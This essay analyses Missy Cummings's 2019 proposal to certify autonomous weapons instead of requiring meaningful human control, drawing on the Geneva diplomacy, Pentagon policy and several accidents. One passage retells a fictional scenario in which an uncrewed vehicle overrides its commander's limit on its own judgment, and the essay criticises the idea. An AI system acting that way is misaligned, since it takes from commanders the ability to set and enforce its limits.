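# Missy Cummings's Case for Certifying Autonomous Weapons Instead of Requiring Meaningful Human Control

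## The article and the debate it entered

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. Much of the discussion has focused on "meaningful human control", the demand that people keep substantive control over the use of force and do more than press a button. In December 2019 Mary L. "Missy" Cummings, an American engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, argued against that demand.

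In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Cummings (2019) argued that people in combat are often too rushed, overloaded and prone to error to exercise "meaningful human control". She proposed that the international community instead require "meaningful human certification". People would decide beforehand that a target is legitimate, and manufacturers and militaries would prove by strict testing that the weapon performs better than humans would in similar circumstances.

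### The author and the article

Cummings was a naval officer and military pilot from 1988 to 1999 and one of the US Navy's first female fighter pilots, according to the author's note in her *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026). She flew the F/A-18, so she had used weapons that did part of the aiming before she entered the debate. She describes part of the job as bringing a radar-guided missile near an enemy aircraft, giving it a first guess at the target's position, firing, and getting away once the missile had its own radar lock.

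After leaving the Navy, she earned a doctorate in systems engineering and researched how people and automation divide tasks. She was a professor at Duke University when she wrote the article and is now at George Mason University. Both halves of her argument draw on that research. She cites her own 2004 conference paper on automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's advice too readily, and her 2019 book chapter on adapting licensing examinations to the certification of autonomous systems.

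The article is short, and IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) published it under the label "Opinion". It has 14 references, four of them to Cummings's own work, and reports no new experiment. Its evidence is two military accidents from the 1990s, published findings on how image-recognition software fails, and her own experience in the cockpit. That is enough to support an argument about policy, but readers who doubt her factual claims about human error or machine accuracy have to check the works she cites.

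More importantly, Cummings cites none of the papers in which campaigners, lawyers and defense analysts had tried to define meaningful human control. To represent supporters of a ban, she cites a 2015 open letter from AI and robotics researchers, which the Future of Life Institute published. Her complaint that interpretations vary widely is fair, and many people in Geneva shared it. But some of those interpretations already included testing, and she doesn't discuss them.

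### Automated and autonomous

Cummings begins by distinguishing automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system applies clear, repeatable rules to unambiguous sensor data, while an autonomous system takes in data about an unstructured world, turns it into information, generates alternatives and decides among them under uncertainty. Many systems fall in between. Her example is the Global Hawk, a large US Air Force surveillance drone that is highly automated and uses a low level of autonomy only when it loses the link to its remote operators and has to land itself at an emergency airfield.

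Diplomats usually apply a different test. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, found that the definitions used by the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the groups campaigning for a ban all require, in slightly different words, that an autonomous weapon be able to select and engage targets without human intervention. This test concerns what the machine does, whereas Cummings's concerns how it reasons, so the same weapon can be autonomous under one and not the other. She classes the Patriot and Iron Dome air defense systems as primarily automated, though she notes that defensive systems of this kind have the authority to launch. She counts the Tomahawk cruise missile as partly autonomous, even though people choose its target before launch, and concludes that offensive autonomous weapons already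 exist. Someone using the diplomats' test could accept everything she reports about the missile and still deny that it is an autonomous weapon.

### The origins of meaningful human control

Amoroso and Tamburrini note that the phrase "meaningful human control" appeared in writing on robotic warfare as early as 2001 or 2002. It entered politics through Article 36, a British campaign group, whose *Killer Robots* (2013) addressed a contradiction in British policy. A government spokesman had just told the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and said this would be legal if someone could show that the controlling system properly assessed the laws of war.

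Article 36 replied that a bare promise of human control settles very little, since a human sets some parameters for any weapon's mission. It asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, and set out what that requires at a minimum:

- **Information.** Operators and planners know enough about the target area, the reason for proposing a given object as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects the weapon will have in that setting.
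- **Action.** A human operator starts the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for its outcome.

The exchange had already covered certification. The doctrine note had warned that testing and certifying the software for such an aircraft would be slow and extremely expensive, and that a machine would struggle to apply proportionality, the rule that expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Article 36 argued that this was not a software testing problem, because the law requires a moral judgment by people who are free to break the rules and choose to keep them. Handing that judgment to machines, it said, would change the nature of the law. Six years before Cummings wrote, campaigners had therefore raised an objection that no accuracy score can answer. Her proposal partly answers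 it, because a human would still decide whether a target is legitimate.

Masoud Zamani, in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), points out that Article 36 first used "meaningful human control" for a duty that applies to attacks, and then for the line between forbidden and permitted weapons. In the second sense, requiring meaningful human control is much the same as banning autonomous weapons, and Cummings treats it that way.

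In 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, agreed to hold expert meetings on autonomous weapons. The first took place in Geneva in May 2014, and 87 countries attended, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nations confront killer robots challenge*. *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, called meaningful human control the main point of common ground, though campaigners had an interest in seeing it that way. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, gave a more reserved account, in which many states welcomed the concept as a basis for discussion while others said it needed more work.

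UNIDIR also noticed that people had begun to drop the reference to individual attacks from Article 36's formula. Control over a weapon system, or over its targeting functions, is a different demand from control over each attack. Some would even say that people exercise enough control by designing a system well and making sure it works reliably, even if nobody approves each attack. This view is close to what Cummings would later call certification.

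### Competing definitions

Early attempts to define meaningful human control set very strict requirements. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, asked that a commander have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate on the target, and a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, objected that hardly any weapon in history would meet these requirements, since a slinger cannot recall a stone after releasing it and commanders have fired without a perfect view of the target since at least the catapult.

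Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, worked the other way round. They read the statements of the phrase's advocates, looked at how soldiers, pilots and ship's crews use weapons now, and asked what those uses have in common. Their answer has three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
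2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have the training to control it.

On this account, a fighter pilot who relies entirely on sensors and computers to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range exercises meaningful control. The crews of defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles without a human pressing a button for each one also exercise it. At least 30 countries have such systems in service.

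The third component makes testing a condition of control, which blurs the choice in Cummings's subtitle, "Meaningful Human Control or Meaningful Human Certification?" Cummings still differs from Horowitz and Scharre on the first component, the informed decision by an operator. She thinks it often fails in practice, and would have humans decide earlier. In defining meaningful human control, Horowitz and Scharre did not necessarily endorse it. They warned that without a clear definition the phrase risked becoming "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". CNAS (2015) told the CCW meeting that April that the components describe how people control non-autonomous weapons today, and left open whether states should adopt the concept.

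In a briefing paper for the 2016 meeting, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the political scientist Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, managing partner of Article 36, derived the requirement from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", has no substantive control. Roff and Moyes acknowledged that "meaningful" served mainly to mark a concept that still needed a collective definition. Their own elements of control were predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action with the possibility of intervention; and accountability. They wanted control to apply before a conflict, during design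 and acquisition, as well as during and after attacks.

Cummings could accept the second premise, but she disputes the hope that a human who does more than press a button will be available at the moment of attack.

A few months before Cummings's article appeared, Amoroso and Tamburrini abandoned the idea of a single standard for all weapons. They adopted the roboticist Noel Sharkey's five-level scale, which runs from a human who selects the target and starts the attack (level one) to a program that does both with no human involvement after planning or activation (level five). The two highest levels of human control would be the default, and states would negotiate exceptions. For targets that planners know and can map in advance, a program could select the target if a human approved it before the attack, because people had in effect made the targeting decision during planning. For systems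 that defend occupied sites or vehicles, a human veto might be enough. Level five would never count as meaningful control. Cummings makes nearly the same distinction, between mapped and emerging targets, but she would let a certified weapon attack emerging targets too.

### Support from both camps, and the American objection

The phrase "meaningful human control" succeeded partly because it was loose. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, imagined three states that all endorse it. The first takes it to mean that a human approves each of the weapon's actions, the second that a human watches and can veto them, and the third that writing the original program was enough control. A supporter of a ban can vote for the phrase because the first reading excludes autonomous weapons, and an opponent can vote for it because the third excludes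 almost nothing. Crootof saw some merit in this, since states often agree on a vague principle and work out its content later, and a flexible term can still apply when technology changes. UNIDIR had made a similar point, noting that the laws of war forbid "unnecessary suffering" without defining it.

The phrase also let diplomats avoid the question of where automation ends and autonomy begins, and they had good reason to do so. In the American opening statement of April 2016, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Meier (2016) said that existing defensive systems such as Patriot were not "lethal autonomous weapons". Two years later, the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) listed Patriot among "defensive autonomous weapon systems".

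Human Rights Watch (2018) reported that by 2018 most states spoke of human control in some form, though a few preferred "intervention" or "judgment", and the adjectives they used included "meaningful", "effective" and "appropriate". China found the concept too general and asked for more detail. Russia said it did not doubt the need for human control over the machine.

The United States was the most persistent critic of the phrase "meaningful human control." Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has required that weapons with autonomous functions be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Meier told the 2016 meeting that the phrase "meaningful human control" was subjective and hard to understand. He preferred the Pentagon's wording because the relationship between human and machine extends across a weapon's whole development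 and use, not just the decision to engage a target.

The United States gave its fullest reasons in the 2018 paper. It argued that the right amount of human involvement varies with the weapon and the setting. In some cases less is better, because a machine can hit an incoming missile faster and more accurately than a gunner can. An operator who controls every aspect of a weapon may still exercise little judgment, approving its recommendations by reflex. Taking control away from a person may also serve that person's intentions. The Air Force, for example, has a system that takes over an aircraft when it detects an imminent crash into the ground and returns control once the danger has passed. On this view, control is a means of obeying the laws of war and should not become an end in itself.

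The argument is good against anyone who equates control with operating the weapon by hand. It is weaker against Article 36 or Roff and Moyes, who had already said that pressing a button reflexively does not count as meaningful control. "Appropriate" is also no more precise than "meaningful", and mainly lets each state decide what is enough.

The talks had moved from informal meetings to a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which drew up possible guiding principles in 2018. The parties to the treaty adopted them in November 2019 with one added paragraph (Article 36, 2019). The principles hold that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, but they do not mention meaningful human control. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS issues draft report after second 2019 meeting* summarizes the added paragraph as saying that human-machine interaction should ensure compliance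 with international law. Human Rights Watch (2019) had complained in March that the draft included no step toward a binding treaty, although most states present had called for one.

Cummings's article came out within weeks of that adoption. Her view of control was close to the American delegation's. Both held that a machine can sometimes carry out a commander's intention better than a person can. But the United States had told the CCW that setting new international standards was impractical because technology would soon make them obsolete. Cummings wanted international standards, with the burden of proof on the arms industry and the military services that buy from it.

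## Why Cummings rejects human control as the requirement, and the replies

Cummings's argument can be reduced to five premises, though she doesn't number them. Some are stronger than others, and the fourth partly works against the rest.

### 1. "Meaningful human control" has no agreed meaning

Cummings considers two things that "meaningful human control" might require. If it requires a person to launch the weapon, that person may be 4,000 miles away, which hardly seems meaningful to her. If it requires a person to watch the weapon until impact, perhaps with the power to abort, it gives people a task at which they are likely to make deadly mistakes.

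Distance is a poor reason to doubt that someone is in control of a weapon, whatever "meaningful human control" means. Nathan Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, points out that soldiers plant anti-tank mines, launch fire-and-forget missiles and fire long-range artillery, and no one thinks these weapons are inherently wrong. He argues that more distance in space or time calls for more precautions but doesn't in itself remove control. Cummings can hardly disagree, since her favorite example of a good weapon flies more than 1,000 miles to its target. In her own account, how much the person knows and how much time they have to think are what matter.

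Both of her readings also place the human at the launch or during the flight, but some of the people who shaped the concept meant something broader. According to the Lieber Institute article, one early contributor later described it as "a set of processes and rules, rather than physical control over weapons systems". If vagueness were enough to reject a requirement, it would also rule out Cummings's "meaningful human certification", which isn't much clearer yet. She leaves its international standards for others to write, and somebody would have to decide which humans a weapon must outperform.

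### 2. People under time pressure often make mistakes

In 1994 US Air Force F-15 fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq as part of Operation Provide Comfort, meant to stop Iraqi attacks on the Kurds. An AWACS, a radar aircraft, helped coordinate them. On April 14 two US Army Black Hawk helicopters carried American, French, British and Turkish commanders and Kurdish personnel across the zone. Someone aboard the AWACS had given the helicopters permission to enter, but the AWACS controller talking to the F-15s didn't know that. The fighter pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board.

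Cummings writes that one government accident investigation found 130 causal human errors behind this accident. The reference list in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine gives her source as a 1997 report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Judging by its title, the report reviews the Air Force's investigation rather than investigating the accident itself. The 130 errors can hardly all be things the pilots did in the last few minutes, which suggests that an entire organization failed.

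Her explanation focuses on the people who fire. When a target is moving and looks threatening, they have little time to identify it, and research has shown that people in that position make biased judgments and overlook relevant information. A pilot must also position the aircraft and watch for surface-to-air missiles. Drone operators are out of danger, but they too have to absorb a lot of information quickly. Even a person paying perfect attention needs about half a second to see a problem and act on it.

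These are separate problems, and the Black Hawk case illustrates only some of them. The half-second lag matters when rockets are incoming, and Cummings uses it to explain why defensive systems such as Patriot and Iron Dome may fire on their own. Horowitz and Scharre had already counted such defenses as compatible with human control. Reacting half a second sooner would have made no difference over Iraq, because the pilots lacked information that someone on the AWACS had. An autonomous weapon in their place would have lacked it too unless someone had sent it.

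The evidence on bias has a similar limit. Here Cummings cites her own 2004 paper on automation bias and a review by Parasuraman and Manzey of complacency and bias in the use of automation. Both concern people working with machines, and they give good grounds for doubting that a human who merely approves a computer's recommendation adds much, a doubt Roff and Moyes shared. They are less relevant to pilots who misidentified two helicopters themselves.

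A single accident also can't show how often pilots err. The premise is still believable in a modest form, and supporters of human control have little reason to deny that rushed people make mistakes. But a military could respond by improving its communications, giving its people more time, or forbidding attacks in conditions where nobody can identify the target properly. Cummings also needs the claim that a machine would do better, which the next two premises address.

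### 3. Against static targets, weapons already do better than pilots

Her other case is the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. The US Air Force hit the embassy with a GPS-guided bomb, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse, which Cummings says was about 500 yards from the coordinates the Central Intelligence Agency had provided. She attributes the error partly to faulty maps and to a review process that failed to catch it, citing R. E. Rasmussen's *The Wrong Target*, a 2007 work from the Joint Forces Staff College, a US military school.

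The bomb went where people had sent it, which supports her claim that weapons of this kind hit fixed targets reliably and that the mistakes come from the humans who pick the target or enter the data. It doesn't support the second premise, though, because time pressure in the cockpit can't explain a mistake that was already in the coordinates. Teams of analysts and weapons specialists plan such missions days or weeks ahead, and a senior official approves the target after consulting lawyers.

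The embassy case is also awkward for Cummings because the failure happened at the stage where her proposal relies on people. Under meaningful human certification, humans would still certify that the target is legitimate, and a more accurate weapon would still have destroyed the embassy. She admits that people make mistakes at this level and replies that the line of accountability is "quite clear", which helps after the event. She also mentions weapons that transmit pictures until impact, giving a pilot a few moments to redirect them if the coordinates are wrong. She doubts that anyone can use those moments well, and she may be right, but after a failed review they are the last chance to notice the error.

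Her main evidence that machines now outperform pilots is the Tomahawk cruise missile. It can deliver a payload similar to a pilot's to within meters of a target over 1,000 miles away, and it doesn't get tired. It navigates by digitized scene mapping, a form of computer vision that relies on maps prepared in advance. Each missile costs about $1 million, and planning its mission takes a lot of time and labor. Cummings says the missile is much more accurate than a pilot, which is easy to believe when the target is a building on a good map, but she gives no figures for either and cites no source.

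The Tomahawk's record is weak evidence about weapons that would have to find targets for themselves. Cummings reserves the word "autonomous" for systems that decide under uncertainty, and people remove most of the uncertainty from a Tomahawk mission beforehand by choosing the target and mapping the ground. She attributes the missile's reliability partly to the fact that its scene mapping does not use machine learning. By her own definition, the missile is closer to automated than autonomous. She concedes part of this objection when she says that only a small percentage of targets are static, well mapped and within the rules of engagement.

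Even for those targets, the comparison involves more than accuracy, because the people on a bridge come and go. A pilot who sees civilians nearby can call off the attack, though Cummings argues stress and workload make this safeguard unreliable. She imagines a future weapon that detects a child in the last seconds and diverts to a less harmful detonation point, and says the missile cannot do this under current versions of human control. So the Tomahawk is better at hitting the building, but she has not shown that it is better at deciding whether to go through with the attack.

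### 4. Against moving targets, machines are still too unreliable

Cummings does support human control for moving or unexpected targets, at least for now. She reports that the US military had spent 20 years or more developing automated target recognition for them and had made slow progress. Newer machine-learning systems still raised too many false alarms, and image recognition could fail when a vehicle was at an unusual angle. She therefore calls human control in current operations "critical". In a drone strike, she thinks a person should still identify the target and approve the launch.

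This concession narrows the dispute considerably. The second premise is that people do worst when a target appears suddenly and time is short, and the fourth is that machines, as of 2019, did worse still. At that time, her certification rule would have approved weapons for static targets and kept humans in charge of nearly everything else. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon excludes weapons for static targets because people have already selected the target. Campaigners for human control could therefore have accepted that result, and would object to her rule only once a machine passed the test.

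But the premise also assumes that a weapon for moving targets must be able to recognize what it sees, and some weapons don't need to. Israel's Harpy NG, for example, circles an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars, which it can attack without further human action. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that relies on radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but perhaps not from a bulldozer or a large tractor, so its users can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or send it out at night, when enemy tanks are still in the field but farmers are very unlikely to be.

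On Wood's approach, a weapon with poor judgment may be acceptable where little judgment is needed. Cummings leaves some room for this, since she asks that a weapon beat humans "in similar circumstances", which could mean in an empty desert. But her division between static and dynamic targets is too coarse to capture it. The weakness of Wood's approach is that it depends on the users' information about the area staying correct. The longer a weapon searches, the more likely it is that someone they didn't expect has driven into the area.

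### 5. A ban or a control rule would block weapons that may one day err less

Cummings argues that fire-and-forget weapons are already beyond human control once launched, so a ban would rule out technology that militaries use now, as well as future weapons that might make fewer mistakes than people. She thinks militaries would be obliged to use a machine if it could be shown to outperform humans against moving targets, which she calls "a very high bar". She is concerned for the attackers as well as the victims, writing that nobody who kills someone by accident ever truly recovers.

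How far the first conclusion holds depends on the wording of the rule. A ban on weapons that select and engage targets by themselves would not cover the Tomahawk. A rule that someone must be able to stop every weapon in flight would cover it, and so would some demands for control over each individual attack. Wood calls such demands a "ban in disguise" and thinks they would outlaw anti-missile defenses that have been in service for decades, and perhaps even simple weapons that scatter their warheads over several targets. Cummings has a good case against strict rules of this kind.

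The second conclusion is weaker, because a treaty can provide for its own revision. Amoroso and Tamburrini, for instance, would have states start from high levels of human control and negotiate exceptions. Cummings's rule would have a similar immediate effect, since she too would keep a weapon from hunting moving targets until it passes its tests. She and they disagree about whether the restriction should be lifted by a test result or by an agreement among states, which could take other things into account.

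Some people would keep the restriction even if a weapon tested well. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025), a paper on the ethics of these weapons, argues that unpredictability need not rule out even self-learning weapons under restricted conditions. But it concludes that weapons with no human supervision should be prohibited, while some supervised ones may be acceptable. That prohibition can't rest on unpredictability alone, and a lower error rate would not necessarily remove the reason for it.

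### Does she replace control or relocate it?

The main reply to Cummings is that her own proposal keeps a form of human control. She writes that the most meaningful form of human control over offensive weapons is "deciding a priori which targets will be prosecuted and under what ...", and she leaves that decision to people. She calls control "illusory" mainly at the moment of attack, when a tired or frightened person has seconds to think. Anyone who already thought that human control covers planning and design could accept much of her proposal and still call it human control.

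Wood develops this idea further than she does, though he is arguing against advocates of real-time control. He argues that even "off-the-loop" weapons, which nobody can guide or override after launch, can be under meaningful human control because people set their limits in advance. They choose the place and time of the attack, the weapon's range and payload, how long it runs before switching itself off, and which sensor readings count as a target. The tighter these limits are, the more the weapon is an extension of its user's will.

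He compares this to a thermostat. If he sets his office to 72 degrees and forgets that a visiting colleague has a medical condition and will fall ill in a cold room, he has used the thermostat carelessly, but it is still under his control. He says the same is true of a weapon, provided that it doesn't keep learning in the field and that its users act in good faith.

That is a sound answer to the claim that control must be continuous, but it makes control a fairly weak safeguard. Wood accepts that a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over his gun, and is exercising it criminally. If so, a weapon can meet the requirement of human control and still endanger everyone nearby. Wood successfully defends the term, but he also shows why requiring human control can't achieve everything campaigners wanted. Some further requirement has to protect people near the weapon, and a demand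 for proven performance, such as Cummings's, is an obvious candidate.

For fixed targets, Cummings only moves human control to an earlier stage, but for moving targets a certificate would replace a human decision, even if the arrangement is still called "control". An official who approves an attack on a particular bridge has decided what the weapon will hit. If the official instead approves attacks on any enemy tank in a valley over the next six hours, the human has approved a description, and the weapon has to identify the objects that fit it. Somebody on the spot would otherwise have made that judgment.

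A more recent proposal has the same difficulty. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) suggest replacing "control" with "command". They borrow from mission command, the military practice in which a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. Machines would have similar freedom within "certified and bounded" limits on their behavior. Hepworth and colleagues credit S. K. Devitt with introducing the term in 2023, for a system of directives that set out in advance what a weapon may do in various situations. The system was modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record their wishes about medical treatment.

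Hepworth and colleagues do not cite Cummings, but they strengthen her case with an argument she didn't make. Constant supervision needs a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam, so a weapon that depends on a human's permission is easier to disable.

Their illustration is a fictional rescue. A commander sends an uncrewed vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to a hospital, with orders to report any detour that adds more than 5 percent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and going around it would add 7 percent. The vehicle's request for guidance fails to get through, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves this afterward. The machine overrode a limit because its software determined that the commander's larger purpose required it. That is reassuring in a rescue, but in an attack the limit might be the edge of a residential district, and approval afterward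 would be of very little use. Cummings wants certified weapons to respect the rules of engagement as conditions change, which is hard to reconcile with a machine that may relax its orders for the sake of the mission.

Writers who refer to Cummings by name have criticized her less than the general debate would suggest. In *Meaningful Human Control of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2020) analyzed 43 documents related to the 2018 Geneva talks to find the values behind different ideas of control. Their paper appeared in the magazine that had published her article a year earlier. In their literature survey, they mention in one sentence her view that people are prone to error under the stress of combat, and they don't dispute it.

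Liu and Xu (2025) discuss the article at more length in *Human-controllable AI* and largely agree with it. They restate Cummings's two layers, the human decision that a target is legitimate and the weapon's tested ability to identify it, and recommend certification for other autonomous systems too, such as self-driving cars. But where Cummings offered certification as an alternative to meaningful human control, they call it "MHC Certification" and treat it as a step toward such control. They adopt this relocation reading without arguing that Cummings was wrong to treat the two as alternatives. It also conflicts with an earlier passage in their chapter, which lists the deployment of autonomous weapons among the high-risk tasks in which AI must serve only as a support tool and humans must make the final decision. A weapon certified to pick out and attack moving targets by itself would break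 that rule, however well it did in tests.

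## What would be certified, by whom, and how this fits current law and diplomacy

Cummings uses "certify" for two different acts. At the strategic layer, a decision maker, usually a senior one, chooses to attack a target such as a building or a person, and thereby certifies that this one target is legitimate in a particular operation, and under what conditions. At the design layer, the company that makes a weapon and the armed service that buys it certify that every weapon of that type can identify and engage an approved target with a better chance of success than a human.

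### The two layers

Certification would change little at the strategic layer. Decisions there have to respect proportionality and distinction (the rule that attackers may aim only at military targets), and senior officials already make them with lawyers available to advise. Cummings asks for "very strict certification criteria" here too, but doesn't say what they would add to existing law. She cares about this layer as much as the other because accurate weapons might make governments less inclined to look for diplomatic solutions. The worry is sensible, but checking that each target is lawful wouldn't address it, because a government can fight an unnecessary war while attacking only legitimate targets.

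She is more specific about the design layer. To attack moving or emerging targets, a weapon would have to be better than people at identifying the target, responding to unexpected events, and following the rules of engagement, a military's orders on when and how to use force. How much better is unclear, because Cummings variously writes "better than human odds," "significantly better than humans," and "better." A weapon that made 98 mistakes where human crews made 100 would pass under the first and third wordings but probably fail under the second.

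Cummings also doesn't name an independent examiner. She wants manufacturers and the military services to certify their weapons to international standards that nobody has written yet. In civil aviation, the manufacturer supplies the evidence, and a regulator with no stake in the sale decides whether to certify the design. Under her proposal, the seller and the customer would certify a weapon that both want to see in service. She may have assumed that some outside body would review their work, but not saying so is a major omission.

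The two accidents Cummings cites involve failures in different layers. The Belgrade embassy bombing was a failure of the strategic layer only, so the bomb would have kept its certificate. In the accident over Iraq, commanders had left pilots to recognize hostile aircraft, so the mistake was in a task that a certified weapon would take over. The pilots also lacked information that someone on the radar aircraft had, so a certificate for such missions would have to cover that aircraft and the communications as well as the missile.

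### Hacking, the burden of proof and liability

A certified weapon would also need strong protection against anyone hacking its software or radio link. Cummings also warns that attackers can exploit weaknesses in the machine's vision, as researchers had already demonstrated on software that reads street signs and recognizes faces. An enemy might then only need to disguise a truck, without breaking into the weapon's systems. The tests would therefore need to include an opponent trying to defeat the weapon, and a weapon that passed one year might fail the next, once enemies had studied it.

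Putting the burden of proof on industry and the armed services matters a great deal, because Cummings also says that engineers do not know how to test such systems for possible errors. Her rule would therefore keep a weapon out of service if no one knew how to test it, whereas the weapon would enter service if critics had to prove it unsafe.

Her last demand is the most radical and the least explained. She says that the United States indemnifies weapons manufacturers against battlefield accidents, and that governments should ban this policy rather than the weapons. She cites no statute or case. Strictly speaking, indemnity means that someone else pays the damages, but American manufacturers often have stronger protection because the claims against them fail in court.

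In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers it knew about and the government did not. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected claims over the Iranian airliner that the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, including claims against companies that built the ship's air defense system.

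Ending indemnity would leave both obstacles in place. Certification might make the protection in *Boyle* easier to claim, because a service that certifies a weapon has presumably approved its design in some detail. To get the accountability Cummings wants, Congress would have to provide that a certificate doesn't protect the manufacturer from liability. It would also need to divide responsibility fairly between manufacturers and commanders. A company could reasonably be held responsible for a weapon that performs worse than its certificate specifies, but hardly for a commander's decision to use it somewhere the certificate doesn't cover.

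### Is accountability for the target "quite clear"?

The embassy bombing gives some support to Cummings's claim that accountability at the strategic layer is "quite clear." In April 2000, eleven months after the attack, the CIA dismissed one mid-level officer and disciplined six other employees, so the government traced the error to particular people.

All seven worked for the agency that had proposed the wrong building. Cummings's scheme would lead one to expect the senior official who gives final approval, who is the certifier in her account. But that official relies on analysts for the location, weapons specialists for the plan and lawyers for the rules. Even when it is clear who had the authority to approve a target, it may be much less clear who is to blame if the file was wrong.

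A strike on February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, raises the same problem. Two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Erfan, a partisan commentator, relayed a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. Those officials attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on artificial intelligence.

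Kalinin (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий* ("A failure of intelligence and technology"), an article for the Ukrainian outlet Focus, identifies the software as the Pentagon's Maven system. The article relies on the same Bloomberg report, so it does not independently confirm the account. The Pentagon had published nothing. An investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the results were still unreleased when CNN reported on the delay, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

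The claim that the information was outdated is easier to accept than any precise claim about the software. In March, Orenstein (2026) had already treated the strike as an intelligence failure in *When Intelligence Fails*. Bloomberg described reliance on AI as one of several contributing causes, a weaker claim than Erfan's headline.

If that account is broadly right, Minab was another accurate strike on the wrong building, this time with the missile that Cummings uses as her model. A design certificate for the Tomahawk would not have helped, because the missile's accuracy was not the problem. The reported role of Maven also exposes a gap in her scheme. She expects planners to spend days or weeks on a static target and assumes that people do the thinking at this stage. Software that proposes or checks targets is not a weapon, so her design layer doesn't clearly cover it, yet an error in that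 software can send a certified missile into a school.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 similarly warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control when AI identifies and recommends targets and leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Cummings made this complaint about pilots. If it now applies to the officials who approve targets, her scheme has lost some of the calm deliberation it depends on. The obvious fix is to test the targeting software as strictly as the weapon and give the official enough time and staff to question its recommendations.

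Outsiders also cannot trace who is accountable when a review is unpublished. Nearly seven months after the strike, they still had to rely on what unnamed officials told reporters.

### What the Pentagon and the laws of war already require

Much of the design layer already exists in American policy. Directive 3000.09, the 2012 policy that demands "appropriate levels of human judgment", already required detailed testing, and the Pentagon kept those requirements, with some changes, when it reissued the directive in January 2023. A system has to go through verification of its hardware and software, and then through realistic test and evaluation, the trials by which a military checks that a system works as required. These have to show that it:

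- functions as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures;
- finishes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stops or asks an operator for further input;
- is robust enough to keep failures that could lead to unintended attacks rare and limited.

The directive also calls for protection against tampering and cyberattack, and for legal review. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They need approval again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. Supervised systems that defend occupied bases or vehicles against incoming attacks don't need these approvals, and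 the deputy secretary can waive them for urgent military need.

The directive requires a weapon to work as its designers expect and its commanders intend, but not to perform better than a human. A weapon could therefore pass while making more mistakes than a trained crew, as long as everybody expected those mistakes and officials found the risk acceptable. Officials following the directive ought to reject a weapon that outperformed human crews on average but failed in ways nobody could foresee, though it might earn Cummings's certificate. Her comparison with human performance would be a useful addition to the Pentagon's test but a poor replacement for it.

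Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state decides who signs the review and how to test the weapon, and need not publish the review. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but reviews its weapons under its own policy. The campaign group that popularized "meaningful human control" is named after Article 36.

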